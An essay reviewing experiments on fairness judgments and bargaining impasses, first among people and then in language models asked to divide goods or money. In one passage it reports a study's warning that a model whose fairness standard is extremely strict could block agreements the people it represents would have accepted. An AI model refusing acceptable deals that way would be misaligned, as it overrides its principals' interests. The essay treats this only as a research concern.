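Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, people who learned their side before reading the case settled less often than people who learned it afterwards, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. Their Bayesian analysis of the replication assigned most of the credibility to a model in which the timing has no effect. They nevertheless call the replication successful.

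These statements can both be true. A Bayesian replication analysis typically compares two predictions for the new data, one based on the size of the original effect and one based on no effect. If the new effect is real but small, it may be closer to zero than to the original effect.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the original experiment found that early knowledge of one's side reduced settlements by 20 percentage points. The replication finds a reduction of 6 points, with a standard error of 6. The new result is one standard error from zero and more than two from the original figure. If errors follow a bell curve, the model with no effect makes the new result about nine times as likely as the model with a 20-point effect. The estimate is still in the original direction, and a true effect of 6 points would fit the data better than either model.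 (An actual analysis would also allow for uncertainty in the original estimate, which would make the contrast less sharp.)

Hippel and Hoeppner attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect they observed in a highly controlled environment. They also asked the players how much weight the various legal arguments deserved. One-sided weighing completely mediated the effect of timing on settlement, meaning that knowing one's side early affected settlement only by changing how people weighed the arguments. This was another reason they called the replication a success.

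That finding supports the original explanation, but in the 1995 procedure people rated sixteen arguments after they had negotiated. If the replication kept that order, someone who had just failed to settle might have rated the arguments in their own favour to justify holding out. Thompson and Loewenstein's results show how much it can matter whether people answer before or after bargaining. The researchers also controlled only when people learned their side, so some other trait could have affected both how people weighed the arguments and whether they settled.

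For forecasting, the size of the effect matters more than whether it exists, because an effect that appears only in the average over many pairs is little help in predicting whether a particular pair will fail. What shrank, however, was the effect of learning one's side early. If the laboratory setting produced less biased readers, learning one's side early would affect settlement less, even if a given amount of bias was just as harmful as before. The replication therefore weakens the claim that being given a side reliably creates large disagreements, but it is less informative about what happens once a large disagreement exists.

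### Sharing the salary budget in Vienna

Gächter and Riedl measured fairness judgments that optimism about a judge could not have affected. In their 45 pairs of students, the quiz winners thought 64.0% of the budget was a fair share for the winner, and the losers thought 61.6% was. The difference is statistically weak (p = 0.078) and much smaller than the gaps in the lawsuit. Most losers accepted that the winner deserved well over half.

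Losers were more inclined than winners to agree that getting more answers right in such a quiz is a matter of chance, but few of them used this as a reason to call an equal split fair.

Disagreements within pairs were much larger than the averages suggest. The fairness gap was positive in 23 of the 45 pairs. When these pairs reached a deal, they took an average of 737 of the 900 seconds allowed, compared with 435 for pairs with a negative gap. Among all pairs that agreed, the correlation between the gap and the time taken was 0.48. The correlation remained after Gächter and Riedl controlled for how far apart the opening offers were, so the private judgments held some information that the opening offers did not.

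Gächter and Riedl also measured each concession as a fraction of the distance between the two offers then on the table. If the winner is asking for 70% and the loser is offering 50%, a winner who drops to 60% has conceded half the distance. In pairs with larger gaps, concessions were smaller (a correlation of −0.28) and came later (0.49). A combined measure that weights early concessions more heavily had a correlation of −0.48 with the gap.

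The judgments also predicted the terms of the deals. The winner's share tended to be higher when the winner had privately named a higher figure (a correlation of 0.55), and also when the loser had (0.31). Winners received 60.5% on average. The most common agreement gave them 67%, the proportional split, and only 11% of agreements were equal splits. Losers who thought the winner deserved more also tended to offer more in their opening offers (a correlation of 0.53). Among winners, the correlation between private judgment and opening offer was only 0.21 and could easily be chance, probably because most winners who made an opening offer had named a figure close to 67%, so their judgments varied little.

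Gächter and Riedl are more cautious about failed negotiations. They write that disagreements are "indirectly related to the fairness judgments". The correlation with bargaining time excludes pairs that failed to agree, so it can't establish a link between fairness judgments and failure.

The timing results suggest how an indirect link could work. People who disagree about fairness concede less and later, which brings them closer to the deadline, and a pair still bargaining in the last few seconds can run out of time. In line with this, pairs that agreed in the final minute had an average gap of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for pairs that agreed earlier. If this account is right, the time limit causes the impasse, and many of the pairs that failed would presumably have agreed with a longer limit.

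The theory gives another reason not to expect many impasses in this experiment. With the weight on fairness that earlier studies found in people, Birkeland and Tungodden's formula still allows a deal when two people's fairness judgments are 17 points apart. Judging by how much the answers varied among winners and among losers, gaps between randomly matched students would have a standard deviation of about 9 points around their average of 2.5, so only two or three of the 45 pairs would have had a gap above 17.

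### When people settle on a different rule

In their other Vienna study, Gächter and Riedl used two sets of claims to compare what people called fair with what people agreed to. Fifty-nine students who were not going to bargain answered the arbitrator question. Another 80 students earned their claims in a quiz and bargained in pairs over the same 2050 points. All shares in the table are the larger claimant's.

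| Claims | Average judged fair | Proportional split | Average agreed | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1640 and 850 | 65.2% | 65.9% | 57.3% | 3 of 12 |
| 1980 and 510 | 75.4% | 79.5% | 58.5% | 6 of 28 |

Making the claims more unequal raised the average fair share by about ten points but the average agreement by only about one. Of the four rules Gächter and Riedl compared, the proportional split was closest to 32 of the 59 judges' answers but to only 4 of the 31 agreements. Eighteen agreements were closest to an equal split and nine to constrained equal awards, a rule that gives people equal amounts but never more than their claim. When Gächter and Riedl ranked the rules by closeness for each pair and averaged the ranks, constrained equal awards came first for both sets of claims.

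Predictions based only on what people called fair would have been wrong about the deals in this study, and furthest off when the claims were more unequal. One reason may be that both sides lost everything if they failed to agree, whatever their claims, which gave the smaller claimant some leverage against a deal that paid them only a fifth of the budget.

Judgments about the more unequal claims varied more from person to person, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points compared with 6.5. If the bargainers' views varied in the same way, randomly matched pairs should have disagreed more about those claims and failed more often. Instead, 21% failed, compared with 25% of pairs with the milder claims. But with three failures in one group and six in the other, the study could have missed even a large difference. And because the judges and the bargainers were different people, the study did not measure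 how far apart each pair's fairness judgments were, so it cannot test whether the pairs that failed were the ones that disagreed most.

The milder claims in the two-claims study were almost identical to the claims in the 45-pair experiment, but winners received 57.3% instead of 60.5%. Everyone in the 45-pair experiment had written down a fair division just before bargaining, while people in the two-claims study went straight from the quiz and the dice to the negotiation. Writing down a figure may have made people hold to it more firmly, as Gächter and Riedl suspect. The difference could also be chance, since only nine pairs with the milder claims reached an agreement.

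### Why deadlock is harder to predict than delay

Part of the reason is statistical. Every pair takes some time to bargain, so every pair provides data on delay. Impasses are much rarer, and a study with 40 or 50 pairs typically has about ten. With so few impasses, a moderate effect of the gap on the impasse rate would often go undetected.

The size of the disagreements also differed between experiments. The failed pairs in the debiasing experiment had been about 42 percentage points apart, as a share of the $100,000 at stake. The average gap in the Vienna experiment was 2.5 points. An older experiment by Roth and Murnighan, which Thompson and Loewenstein describe, falls between these. Two people divided 100 lottery tickets, each giving its holder a one per cent chance of a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. An equal division gave both the same chance of winning, while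 giving 80 tickets to the player with the smaller prize made their expected winnings equal.

When the $5 player knew both prizes, that player argued for 80 tickets and the $20 player argued for an equal division, which left them 30 points apart. They failed to agree more often than when the $5 player did not know both prizes. Here a second plausible standard of fairness did raise the rate of failure, and optimism about a judge's ruling could not have been the cause because there was no judge. However, the players stated these positions while negotiating, and their private judgments may have been less extreme.

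The experiments fit, but don't establish, the idea that moderate gaps between people's private fairness judgments delay agreement and only large gaps prevent it. The lawsuit combined large gaps with an uncertain award, and no experiment here compared small and large gaps while keeping the payoff from failing to agree fixed and known.

Evidence from real disputes points in the same direction but is even weaker. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein surveyed representatives of teachers' unions and school boards about which other districts they considered comparable to their own, and reported that self-serving bias in the answers was related to negotiation impasses. Autor objects that the representatives may have answered strategically, that some unmeasured feature of a district may have produced both the one-sided comparisons and the strikes, and that the researchers did not assign anyone to a side.

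Another difficulty in applying the method to language models is that a judgment's predictive value may depend on whether the model knows its side when asked. In Vienna, only the judgments of people who already knew their side were related to how they bargained. In the lawsuit, people who formed their judgments before learning their side reached an impasse less often. On this evidence, a judgment made after a model learns its side should be the better predictor, and a neutral judgment might predict little. Two models' neutral judgments could still be useful if they differ by much more than those of two students from the same university.

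The human studies also leave largely untested how well the measure forecasts outcomes in cases that researchers did not use to fit it (its predictive validity). Their equations and correlations describe the same pairs they were calculated from. Thompson and Loewenstein came closest to a new test by finding a similar correlation, about 0.5, in two different disputes. But they fitted a new equation to the second dispute instead of using the first one to predict it. For a pair that agrees completely about what is fair, one equation predicts a strike of 5.4 days and the other 8.3 days.

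## What split do language models call fair when they judge as outsiders?

The fairness gap can predict impasses only if models give different answers. If every model, asked as an outsider, gave the larger claimant 67% of the salary budget, the gap between any two models would be zero. Researchers have asked models to divide things between other people in several studies, and the answers often differ. But most of these studies concern items that people value differently. No published study appears to have tested how models would divide a fixed sum between two people with unequal claims, as Gächter and Riedl asked their students to do.

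### Three items and two people

Dividing items raises different questions of fairness from dividing money. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrate these questions with three items and two people, here called Ann and Ben. Ann values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each person's benefit is the sum of the values they place on the items they receive. Whoever divides the items does not have to give out all of them.

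| Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's benefit | Ben's benefit | Total | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 | 35 | 70 | Equal benefit |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 | 40 | 85 | No envy |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 | 65 | 110 | The most for the worse-off person |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 | 40 | 120 | The highest total |

A division is envy-free if nobody, by their own values, would prefer what someone else received. The second row is envy-free, because Ann values her item at 45 and Ben's at 20, while Ben values his at 40 and Ann's at 35. The equal division in the first row is not, because Ann would prefer Ben's item. The last row is not envy-free either, because Ben values Ann's two items at 60 and his own at only 40. In this example, handing out all three items always leaves someone envious, so avoiding envy requires throwing one away.

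The split with the highest total value is by far the easiest of these to find, because you only have to give each item to whoever values it most, whereas finding an equal split means comparing whole combinations of items.

### How far the models disagree

Hosseini and Khanna tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in a 2007 questionnaire. Each problem had a few recipients and three to six items, and three also included money. The researchers asked each model for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem. They let it answer in its own words, then used a second prompt to have it put its answer into a standard format.

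The next table gives the percentage of answers that met each criterion. One answer can meet several, so the rows don't add up to 100.

| | Equal benefit | No envy | Most for the worst-off | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
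| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |

(In two of the ten problems the respondent was also one of the recipients, so these figures are not purely neutral judgments.)

All four models chose equal benefit far less often than people did, at rates within two percentage points of each other. The models differed much more on the other criteria. Llama chose the highest total about twice as often as Claude did, and envy-free divisions about half as often.

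The differences are easier to see in single problems. The table below shows each model's most common answer to each of two problems in which it divided items among three other people. Each cell lists the three people's benefits and how often the model gave that answer.

| | Problem 2 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47, 48, 43 (29%) | 48, 60, 52 (43%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47, 48, 43 (77%) | 48, 60, 52 (57%) |
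| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47, 93, 20 (36%) | 48, 40, 52 (29%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 47, 93, 20 (62%) | 48, 20, 97 (69%) |

In problem 2, Gemini and Llama usually gave the third person 20 instead of 43, which let the second person have 93. In problem 6, Llama's usual answer gave the second person 40 fewer points than GPT-4o's and Claude's did, and raised the total by only 5, from 160 to 165. Recipients negotiating through these models would have had large disagreements to resolve.

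Models disagree less when the criteria favor the same division. In Problem 5, one division is envy-free, does the most for the worst-off person and gives the highest total, and both people and models chose it more often than any other. The rules for dividing the salary budget also give the same split when the claims are equal.

The percentages in brackets also show that a model's answer can vary between runs. GPT-4o's most common answer to problem 2 appeared in only 29 of 100 runs. An average would hide this variation. Suppose a model gives the larger claimant 50% in half its runs and 67% in the other half. Its average is 58.5%, a figure it never recommended. If two copies of this model each drew an answer independently, they would disagree by 17 points in half of their pairings, but the average gap would be zero because each copy would give the higher figure equally often. A researcher should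 therefore record the spread of a model's answers as well as the average.

In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) ran a much larger test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used 200 randomly generated problems for each combination of settings, with two to ten people per problem and most often five people and fifteen items. They added 4,835 real problems from Spliddit.org, a website that divides goods for its users. The prompt asked for a fair allocation without defining fairness. The model had to give every item to someone and reply with only the allocation, with no reasoning.

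Some envy is often unavoidable when every item must go to someone, so Cookson and colleagues mainly used a looser test. A division passes if, whenever one person envies another, removing one item from the other's share would end the envy. A division that fails gets a partial score. For example, if someone values their own items at 20 and another person's items at 40 even without the best one, the score drops to 50%. The total is also given as a percentage of the highest total possible.

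| | Average envy score (higher means less envy) | Average total, as % of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 | 94 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17 | 94 |
| Algorithm that maximises the product of benefits | 100 | 86 |

The algorithm's scores show that a division passing the envy test was always available, and that choosing it would have lowered the total by only six to eight points on average. Models told to be fair mostly produced a high total instead.

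The three models reached similar totals and differed mainly in how much envy they left, with Gemini scoring about half as well as the other two. As the researchers made some people value everything more highly than others did, all three models' envy scores fell quickly while their totals stayed high. All three left less envy in the Spliddit problems than in the random ones.

The two studies give different impressions of how much models prioritize avoiding envy, probably because their tasks differed. Hosseini and Khanna's models could leave items out, and Claude often gave each person one item they valued highly and discarded the rest, which avoids envy in small problems. Cookson and colleagues didn't allow discarding, but when there were exactly as many items as people, their models similarly tended to give everyone the same number of items, even if this lowered the total value. With more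 items than people, the models moved towards giving each item to whoever valued it most.

Cookson and colleagues looked for patterns common to all three models because such patterns may come from training text that the models largely share, in which case later models should show them too. This would make impasses harder to predict, because training that pushes models towards the same view of fairness also narrows the gaps between their neutral judgments.

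The models in both studies date from 2024. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, many of them newer, on a different kind of allocation. Each model handed out a long series of tasks to twelve smaller language models of unequal ability, where receiving a task counted as a benefit. After every round, it was told how efficient and how equal its allocation had been so far. Equality scores, where 1 means that everyone receives the same number of tasks, ranged from 0.415 for GPT-5 (in its high-reasoning setting) to 0.637 for Kimi K2. Every model allocated tasks less equally than random assignment, which scored 0.817. The newer models also favor productivity over equality, but they still differ considerably in how strongly they favor it.

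### A different principle or a mistake?

The reason two models differ matters for a forecast. A model that follows a principle should apply it again when it negotiates, but one that has miscalculated may produce a different figure next time or give up its figure once the other side points out the error.

Gemini's usual answer to problem 6 looks like a mistake. It gave the three people 48, 40 and 52, while GPT-4o and Claude usually gave them 48, 60 and 52. Gemini's split leaves the second person 20 points worse off and nobody better off. It is not more equal either, since the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is 12 points in both splits.

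In other tests, Hosseini and Khanna told the models directly which goal to pursue in the problem with Ann and Ben. The results suggest that such failures are common. When the goal was the highest total, the models found it in 88% to 100% of runs. When the goal was equal benefit, GPT-4o succeeded in 16% of runs, Claude in 12%, and Gemini and Llama in 1% each. How rarely models choose equal divisions is therefore weak evidence of whether they treat equality as fair. Their explanations show that they hand out items one at a time to people who value them highly, which seldom produces equal benefits. In some explanations, the models also compare numbers wrongly or misuse the definitions of fairness.

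Inability to find an equal division doesn't fully explain why models don't call it fair. In problem 7, three people share three items and 5 units of money. One assignment of the items gives them 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. When asked for the fairest allocation, 55% of people chose this one. GPT-4o chose it in only 8% of runs, but found it in 37% when told to equalise benefits. Cookson and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o and Gemini kept envy from growing if the prompt stated the goal as a purely mathematical condition, without mentioning fairness.

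The best evidence that models hold different principles of fairness comes from questions that don't require them to construct a division themselves. When Hosseini and Khanna listed complete divisions to choose from, GPT-4o and Claude mostly picked the equal one, while Gemini and Llama almost never did. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues surveyed four open models about income distributions, using John Rawls's device of choosing without knowing one's own future position. Phi4 tended to favour equality, while gemma3 tended to favour a high total income or taking risks. But someone choosing this way has a stake in the result, so a willingness to gamble can be mistaken for a view about fairness.

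Asking models to rate finished divisions also gives different results from asking them to produce one. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), models rated envy-free divisions as fair more often than divisions that met only weaker standards, as people did. Most models, especially those with advanced reasoning, rated envy-free divisions as fair more often than people did and the others less often. The models that Cookson and colleagues tested, by contrast, produced divisions with a great deal of envy. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a model may well recognise a fair division that it would not have produced.

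In Shi and colleagues' results, only some differences between models look like different priorities. Kimi K2 scored higher than Hunyuan-TurboS for equality (0.637 against 0.446) but lower for efficiency (47.6 against 69.5), which fits that explanation. A different view of fairness is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, because GPT-5 scored lower for both equality (0.415 against 0.490) and efficiency (44.3 against 68.9).

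### Paying people for unequal work

In the study closest to the salary case, *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues asked models to reward two people who contributed unequally. They described a game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant puts in some percentage of their strength as effort, and the force they produce is strength times effort. The researchers gave 55 such cases to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 and asked how large a bonus, from 0 to 10, each contestant should get. They compared the models' answers with people's answers from earlier experiments.

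Models' bonuses followed force most closely, while people's followed effort. Suppose one contestant has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, and the other has a strength of 5 and uses 60%. Both produce a force of 3, so a judge who rewards force pays them equally, while a judge who rewards effort pays the weaker one twice as much. If the bonuses came out of a single sum, the weaker contestant would get 50% when the judge rewards force and 67% when the judge rewards effort.

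This 17-point gap between people and models is the same size as the gap between an equal split and a proportional split of the salary budget. The same principle best described all three models, which were all made by OpenAI, but their answers were not identical. The correlation between their bonuses and people's ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, depending on the model and on whether the contestants lifted the box. A model could also give both contestants 10, whereas in dividing a fixed sum, giving one person more leaves less for the other.

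Economists have an experiment that forces this choice on people. In the version in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), pairs of workers spend five minutes encrypting text, and one worker in each pair wins all the pay, based on either better performance or a coin flip. An outsider who knows which worker won can then move $0 to $6 to the loser, in steps of 50 cents. Each answer is an exact amount, which a fairness gap requires, and comparing the two kinds of contest shows how much inequality outsiders accept because someone performed better. No one seems to have run a version with language models. *EconEvals* (2025) has models assign workers to tasks, but it instructs them to maximise revenue and to keep pay equal, so their answers would not show what they consider fair without being told.

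### What carries over to a sum of money

Suppose a model has to divide the 2050 points, each worth the same to both people, and ignores the claims. Equal benefit and doing the most for the worse-off person both require giving each person 1025 points. So does avoiding envy, because anyone who received less would prefer the other's share. Maximising the total doesn't favour any split, since every split adds up to 2050. Llama and Claude differed greatly on these criteria when dividing items, but here the criteria would give them no reason to choose different splits.

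The two models could still disagree about how much the claims should count, but the item problems didn't test this because they contained no claims. How models treat people's tastes is weak evidence of how they would treat an earned claim that the budget can no longer cover. A two-person claims problem, in the standard form that *The exclusion dilation operator for bilateral claims problems* (2026) uses, consists only of two claims and an amount to divide. The arithmetic is far easier than with fifteen items, since a model that wants a proportional split only has to work out two thirds of 2050. Differences between models are therefore more likely to reflect a difference of principle.

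Models may agree on the proportional split. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) calls it the rule most used in practice, so it is probably common in training text too, and it was the closest rule to more than half of the Vienna judges' answers. A model might instead apply a rule from the Talmud, under which each side first concedes whatever it does not claim. The larger claimant concedes 390 points (2050 minus 1660) and the smaller claimant concedes 1220 (2050 minus 830). They split the remaining 440 equally, which gives the larger claimant 1440 points, the same as under the equal-losses rule. That is less than four percentage points above the proportional split, far too little to cause an impasse under Birkeland and Tungodden's formula.

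A larger gap would need a model that favours an equal split despite the claims. Results from one of Hosseini and Khanna's problems with money hint that some models might. Everyone valued the items identically, and dividing the money unequally would have made up for the unequal value of the items. GPT-4o often divided it that way, but Claude, Gemini and Llama split the money equally. If this habit extended to claims, one model would answer 50% where another answered 67%. With the more unequal claims from the second Vienna study, 1980 and 510, the same two principles would give answers almost 30 points apart.

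## How much does the wording of the question change the answer?

If one model judges 67% a fair share for the larger claimant and another judges 50% fair, the difference might come partly from how the question was asked. A wording that raises one model's answer by ten points but not the other's can create a fairness gap or hide one. An experimenter has to choose which word to use for fairness, what form the answer should take, whether the model may decline to choose, whether it reasons before answering, and how many times to ask. No published study appears to have compared these choices on questions about dividing money between parties with unequal claims, but several have compared them on related questions.

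### Fair, acceptable, or what an arbitrator would award

Questions that sound alike can measure different quantities. For example, a model representing the smaller claimant might consider 50% fair for that side but be willing to settle for 40%.

| Question | What the answer measures | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| What share would be fair? | The fair share | 50% |
| What is the smallest acceptable share? | The fair share minus the tolerance | 40% |
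| What would an arbitrator award? | A prediction of someone else's decision | 33%, if the model expects a proportional split |

Accurate answers to the second question would show directly whether a deal exists. But whether a share is acceptable depends on who receives it, so the question only makes sense once the model has a side. The Vienna question was what would be fair from an arbitrator's point of view. If asked instead what an arbitrator would do, a model might report how arbitrators usually decide, even if the model itself would call a different split fair.

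*Fair Like Us?* compared how models and people answered differently worded questions. The human answers came from an earlier experiment with 150 participants. For each model, the researchers simulated 150 participants, paired each with a human, and asked the model the same ten questions in the same order, for a total of 1,500 answers per model. The model could see its earlier questions and answers. In each question, four pirates have divided ten items, and the participant is one of the pirates. The questions came in five versions, called treatments.

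| Treatment | Whose items the participant sees | Whose valuations it sees | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own | Its own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Everyone's | Its own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Everyone's | Its own | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Everyone's | Its own and others' | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Everyone's | Its own and others' | Keep your share or swap? |

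The researchers counted an answer of "acceptable" or "keep" as a judgment that the share was fair. The next table gives the percentage of shares that people and models judged fair. The first two columns compare treatment 1 with treatment 2. The "acceptable" column combines treatments 2 and 4, and the "keep or swap" column combines treatments 3 and 5.

| | Sees own items | Sees all items | "Acceptable?" | "Keep or swap?" |
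|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 86 | 73 | 31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 36 | 69 | 63 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 43 | 42 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 45 | 43 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77 | 73 | 58 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 14 | 25 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 19 | 28 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 19 | 30 | 26 |

Some drop from the third column to the fourth is expected, since you can find your share acceptable and still prefer someone else's. But the size of the drop varied, and DeepSeek-R1's figure rose. Phi-4 looks much easier to satisfy than DeepSeek-R1 on the "acceptable" question (63% against 25%) but harder to satisfy on the "swap" question (26% against 46%), so a researcher who used only one question to compare them would have reached a conclusion that the other question reverses.

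The reasoning that three of the models wrote out suggests why. The researchers had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the criterion behind each answer. When the models saw only their own items, they mostly checked whether their share was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they were offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain, in 65% to 97% of answers about divisions that left someone envious. When they were asked whether their share was acceptable and could see everyone's items, they tended to use the quarter test if they knew only their own valuations, and to check for envy if they also knew the others'. The criterion therefore depended more on the question and the information than on the division, except that the models cited the absence of envy in envy-free divisions whatever the question. A second labelling model substantially agreed with the first, though written reasoning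 does not always reliably show what produced an answer.

Models also judged fewer shares favourably when the question used "fair" instead of "acceptable", as one would expect if they tolerate some shares that they consider less than fair. The change was smaller for models with advanced reasoning, which may tolerate few such shares or may treat the two words as synonyms. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted every envy-free share but under 1% of the shares that met only a weaker standard, being worth at least what a person could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst. People accepted 81% of the first group and 46% of the second. *Fair Like Us?* warns that a model this strict could block agreements that the people it represents would have accepted, although the study did not have models negotiate.

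Changing the story had less effect than changing the question. The researchers replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors or refugees, replaced the treasure with prizes or disaster relief, and told some models that they were generous or selfish. The models' ranking of fairness standards and their overall differences from people persisted despite these changes. *TPvG* (2026) found something similar when models traded money against harm to others. Richer descriptions changed the amount they kept by only £0.18 on average, while giving them a sequence of decisions instead of one raised it by £6.03.

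One model's answers can change a lot with the wording even when the overall pattern is stable. When Phi-4 saw only its own items, it accepted every share worth at least a quarter of the total if the goods were pirate treasure, but only 27% of such shares if they were relief supplies being divided by refugees. Telling it to be selfish cut its acceptance rate from 100% to 3%. When forecasting for a particular pair of models, it is therefore safer to use the same story in the fairness question as in the negotiation.

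All the questions in *Fair Like Us?* addressed the model as someone receiving a share, so the answers were own-side judgments. Nobody in the story had earned a larger share than anyone else. The study shows that wording can change which principle a model applies, but it doesn't estimate how far a change of wording would move an outsider's division of 2050 points.

### Amounts, lists and yes-or-no answers

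A yes-or-no question, such as whether 67% would be fair for the larger claimant, doesn't produce a number that can be subtracted from another answer. A researcher could repeat the question with many percentages to find where the answer changes, but the words "yes" and "no" can also affect the answer.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave twenty moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials. Some questions asked whether the model approved of a course of action and others asked whether it opposed it, so a model with a consistent view should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. When the question listed "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off endorsed the same course about 91 percentage points less often if endorsing it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". Huang's breakdown implies a difference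 of about 49 points when "no" came first, so the model was reacting to both the word and the order of the answers.

Asking the question both ways and averaging the answers cancels this kind of bias, but a model can show little difference between the two wordings and still be biased. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no difference between the "approve" and "oppose" questions. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, the model still favored whichever answer affirmed the statement, by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias.

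Numerical ratings were much steadier. Across 24 equivalent versions of the rating question, a model's rating of a dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings also agreed closely with decisions the models stated in their own words (median correlation 0.87). Asking for an exact number of points is more like asking for a rating than asking a yes-or-no question, so these results favour asking for amounts, though Huang did not test divisions of money.

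The question can also offer a list of divisions. In another Vienna survey, Gächter and Riedl described the rules for dividing the budget and asked people to rank them by attractiveness. The proportional rule came first, as it had when other people named the amounts themselves. Models may be less consistent, since two of the four that Hosseini and Khanna tested mostly chose equal divisions from a list but rarely produced them themselves.

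The options offered also affect the answer. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes a pilot study in which models could favour themselves, favour others or choose a balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time, so the researchers removed it. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) found that adding compromises to two-option dilemmas substantially changed the choices of fifteen models. In the salary case, models that would otherwise disagree might choose a split halfway between equal and proportional if it were listed. Leaving it out might make them look further apart than they are. According to the literature review in *GYROval* (2026), researchers disagree about whether forced choices exaggerate or understate the differences they are meant to measure.

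A smaller problem with freely stated amounts is that people round them. Gächter and Riedl found that answers clustered at multiples of 50 points, a step of about 2.4% of the budget. With claims of 1640 and 850, they therefore treated both 1350 and 1400 points as consistent with a proportional split. If models round in the same way, a gap of two percentage points between their answers may be due only to rounding.

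Whether a model reasons before it answers can also change the result. In Huang's experiment, asking for reasoning changed the biases but generally didn't remove them. Without extended reasoning, however, Claude Opus 5 favored particular words, positions and labels, while at its maximum reasoning setting all of these effects were small and its average view of the dilemmas had barely changed. Reasons that a model writes after its answer can't have influenced that answer, so they are weaker evidence of the principle it applied. If a model will be able to reason before each offer in the negotiation, it makes sense to let it reason before answering the fairness question too.

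### Letting the model decline to choose

A model may have no firm view about what is fair, and a question that requires an answer will hide this. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They first asked each model which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority, and treated its answers as its stated preferences. They then gave it 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which each action favoured some values over others, and treated its choices as its revealed preferences. Each set of answers produced a ranking of the same 16 values. The researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

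In the forced version, the model had to pick one of the two options. In the other version, it could also answer that they were equal or that it depended, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Could decline | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
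| Could decline | Could decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could decline to state a preference, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. Forcing an answer had apparently turned many weak preferences into arbitrary choices, and the stated ranking predicted behaviour better once these were removed. In the last row, so many models declined to choose in the dilemmas that few decisive choices remained to build a ranking from, so the result does not show that models act against their values.

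The same thing could happen with a sum of money. A model that judges several divisions equally fair will still name one if the question requires it, and the gap between its answer and the other model's would look as precise as a gap between two firm judgments. Such a model might accept a wide range of deals, though nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers can reasonably exclude noncommittal answers to the fairness question, but it would be a mistake to exclude negotiations in which neither side commits to anything, because these may end in the impasses the study is trying to predict.

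Mahajan and colleagues also showed each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. Agreement did not reliably improve, and for Claude models it fell. So reminding a model of its earlier fairness judgment before it negotiates may not make it follow that judgment.

### How noise hides a real relationship

Even with a good question, a model's answers will vary from run to run. Reliability is the fraction of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not noise. Researchers often estimate it by taking the measurement twice and correlating the results. As *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains, low reliability limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. If the other quantity contains no noise,

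observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose the true correlation between the fairness gap and the impasse rate is 0.50. If the reliability of the gap is 0.6, the measured correlation will average about 0.39. At a reliability of 0.4, even a perfect correlation would be measured as only about 0.63. Lower reliability also means that a study needs more pairs of models. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% significance level requires about 29 pairs if the correlation is 0.50, but about 50 if it is 0.39.

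Averaging many answers reduces noise. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers questionnaire items that 50 models answered more than once. For three items with identical prompts, the two answers matched 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. Averages over a different set of 35 repeated items correlated at 0.915.

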